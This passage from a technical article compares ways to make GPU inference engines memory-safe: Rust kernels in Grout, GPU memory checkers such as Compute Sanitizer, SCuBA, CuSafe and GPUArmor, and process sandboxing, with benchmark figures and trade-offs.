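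The researchers used cuTile Rust to build Grout, an inference engine for Qwen3 models. Of its 25 kernels, 22 contain no unsafe code, and the other three contain six one-line unsafe blocks. Grout generated up to 171 tokens a second with a small model, compared with 164 for vLLM and 166 for SGLang on the same GPU. The tests ran one request at a time, so they don't show how Grout would perform on a busy server. The researchers also ran them before fixing some safety problems in the code that runs on the CPU.

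Grout still uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's precompiled library, for its large matrix multiplications, and Rust can't check what cuBLAS does in memory. candle and mistral.rs support cuTile Rust, but only as an option. The safety of the rest of their GPU work depends on other kernels.

### Memory checks on the GPU

Developers can check existing GPU code for errors with Compute Sanitizer, the NVIDIA tool that GPU-Fuzz used. Its memcheck tool mainly detects accesses to addresses outside any allocated block. It usually misses a kernel that runs past the end of one tensor into another, because the address is still valid.

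Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, tested this with small programs that each contain one known violation. Memcheck detected 18 of 144 violations, with the same results on three GPU models. It caught accesses to memory that a program had just released, but missed them once the program had reused that memory. It caught two of ten out-of-bounds accesses to ordinary GPU memory allocated from the CPU.

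The researchers chose the tests to cover many kinds of violation, so the total of 18 out of 144, or 12.5%, is not a detection rate for real bugs. For example, 38 of the 144 concern local memory, which belongs to a single GPU thread. Tarek Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2025) examined 28 GPU workloads in *GPUArmor*, and none used local memory. The missed overflows between neighbouring blocks are more relevant to runtimes. PyTorch makes them even harder to detect, because it normally requests GPU memory in large chunks and divides them among its tensors itself. Developers should turn this off when they run a memory checker.

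A checker of this kind also finds only errors that occur during the test. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluid simulation that always starts 256 threads in each group, numbered 0 to 255. Each thread uses its number as an index into an array whose size depends on the user's settings. With the smallest settings the array has only 24 elements, so the higher-numbered threads index past its end, but the checker misses this error if the test uses a large enough array.

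The SCuBA tool finds such errors without running the program. It works out how the CPU code calculates each array's size and how the GPU code calculates each index, then uses a constraint solver to look for any input that makes an index too large. In 20 programs, it found 45 errors that Compute Sanitizer missed and raised no false alarms. One of the examples reads its indices from an input file without checking them, much like the `g_idx` flaws described earlier. SCuBA analyses C++ and GPU code, so it would probably miss a check that a framework makes in Python.

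Other tools check accesses while a program runs and could in principle stay on in production:

| Tool | How it detects errors | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | Looks for addresses outside any block | Slowdown above 10% | GMSBench, 18 of 144 violations |
| CuSafe | Stores each block's bounds beside it and a tag in each pointer | 13% slower, 0.3% more memory | 44 speed tests, including two Llama language models |
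| GPUArmor | Looks up each block's address and size with help from new hardware | 2.3% slower | Simulation of 28 workloads |
| cuTile Rust | Checks positions before or during a kernel | Up to 2% slower after optimization | Two kernels |

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CuSafe*, report better coverage than existing GPU checkers on 33 test programs. CuSafe works on NVIDIA GPUs that people already own, which makes it the most practical candidate for existing kernels. But a company that keeps 100 GPUs fully busy would need about 13 more to make up for the slowdown, so it might prefer to run CuSafe on a few test servers with a copy of real requests.

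GPUArmor would have lower overhead but needs a new hardware component, a small cache that holds the bounds of recently used blocks. A small cache works well because a kernel tends to use only a few blocks at a time. The simulated workloads came from scientific computing, graphics and mobile networks, so the 2.3% figure may not apply to language models.

Developers can also reduce the slowdown from Compute Sanitizer's approach by compiling the checks into the program. NVIDIA added a compiler option for this in CUDA 13.1, but it can raise false alarms for some memory that the CPU and GPU share. Proofs like those in *KernelArmor* avoid both the slowdown and the dependence on test inputs.

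### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox is a process that the operating system allows to do very little. For an image decoder, an administrator could allow a single connection to the main server and block access to files, secrets and the rest of the network. An attacker who takes over the decoder can then use only that connection, unless they also find a flaw in the operating system.

Chromium's developers use both sandboxes and safe languages to follow their Rule of 2. Under this rule, code should have no more than two of three risky properties: it processes untrusted input, it is written in a memory-unsafe language, or it runs with high privileges. A C++ model loader that reads strangers' files inside the main server process has all three. Its developers can fix this by rewriting it in Rust or moving it into a sandbox.

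The evidence for sandboxes is less precise than for the other two approaches, because neither of Google's posts measures how much harm sandboxes prevented. Vander Stoep, an advocate of Rust, argues that sandboxes and similar protections were essential but expensive, and did not provide enough assurance by themselves. The post still recommends several layers of defence.

The three approaches have different effects on the same failures:

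| Failure | Memory-safe language | Bounds-checked C++ library | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write past the end of a block | Stops the program first | Stops it first, if the code uses a checked type | Confines the damage to one process |
| Use after free | Prevents it in safe code | No protection | Confines the damage to one process |
| Code execution through pickle | No protection | No protection | Limits what the code can reach |
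| Crash | Can still occur after a failed check | Can still occur after a failed check | Other processes keep running |
| Leak of another user's prompt from the same process | Prevents invalid reads, but not mistakes in program logic | Prevents some invalid reads | No protection |

The main weakness of a sandbox around a whole inference server is that it doesn't stop leaks of data the server can already access. For instance, an attack that triggered an invalid read in Ollama's quantizer needed only memory and files that the process was already allowed to use. A sandbox would have helped only by keeping secrets such as access keys out of that process. If Ollama had converted each upload in a separate process, the invalid read could not have exposed prompts, because that process would not have held any.

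Running a separate process for each customer would also protect prompts, but it would take much more memory. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so ten processes with their own copies need 160 GB. The engine also couldn't batch requests from different customers, so it would use the GPU less efficiently. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a few customers with very sensitive data. Most servers can more easily isolate decoding, file conversion and model loading checks, which don't need access to anyone else's prompts.

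The main server still has to check whatever a sandboxed process returns. Triton's Python backend ran in a separate process, but unchecked pointers in the memory it shared with the main server undermined that separation.

A process that runs GPU kernels is harder to isolate than a decoder because it needs access to the GPU's driver, a large body of privileged code. Singh and colleagues cite research in which attackers used GPU memory errors to corrupt the CPU's memory. Kernels can directly access CPU memory that a program has set aside for fast transfers, and an out-of-bounds write there can change data outside the GPU.
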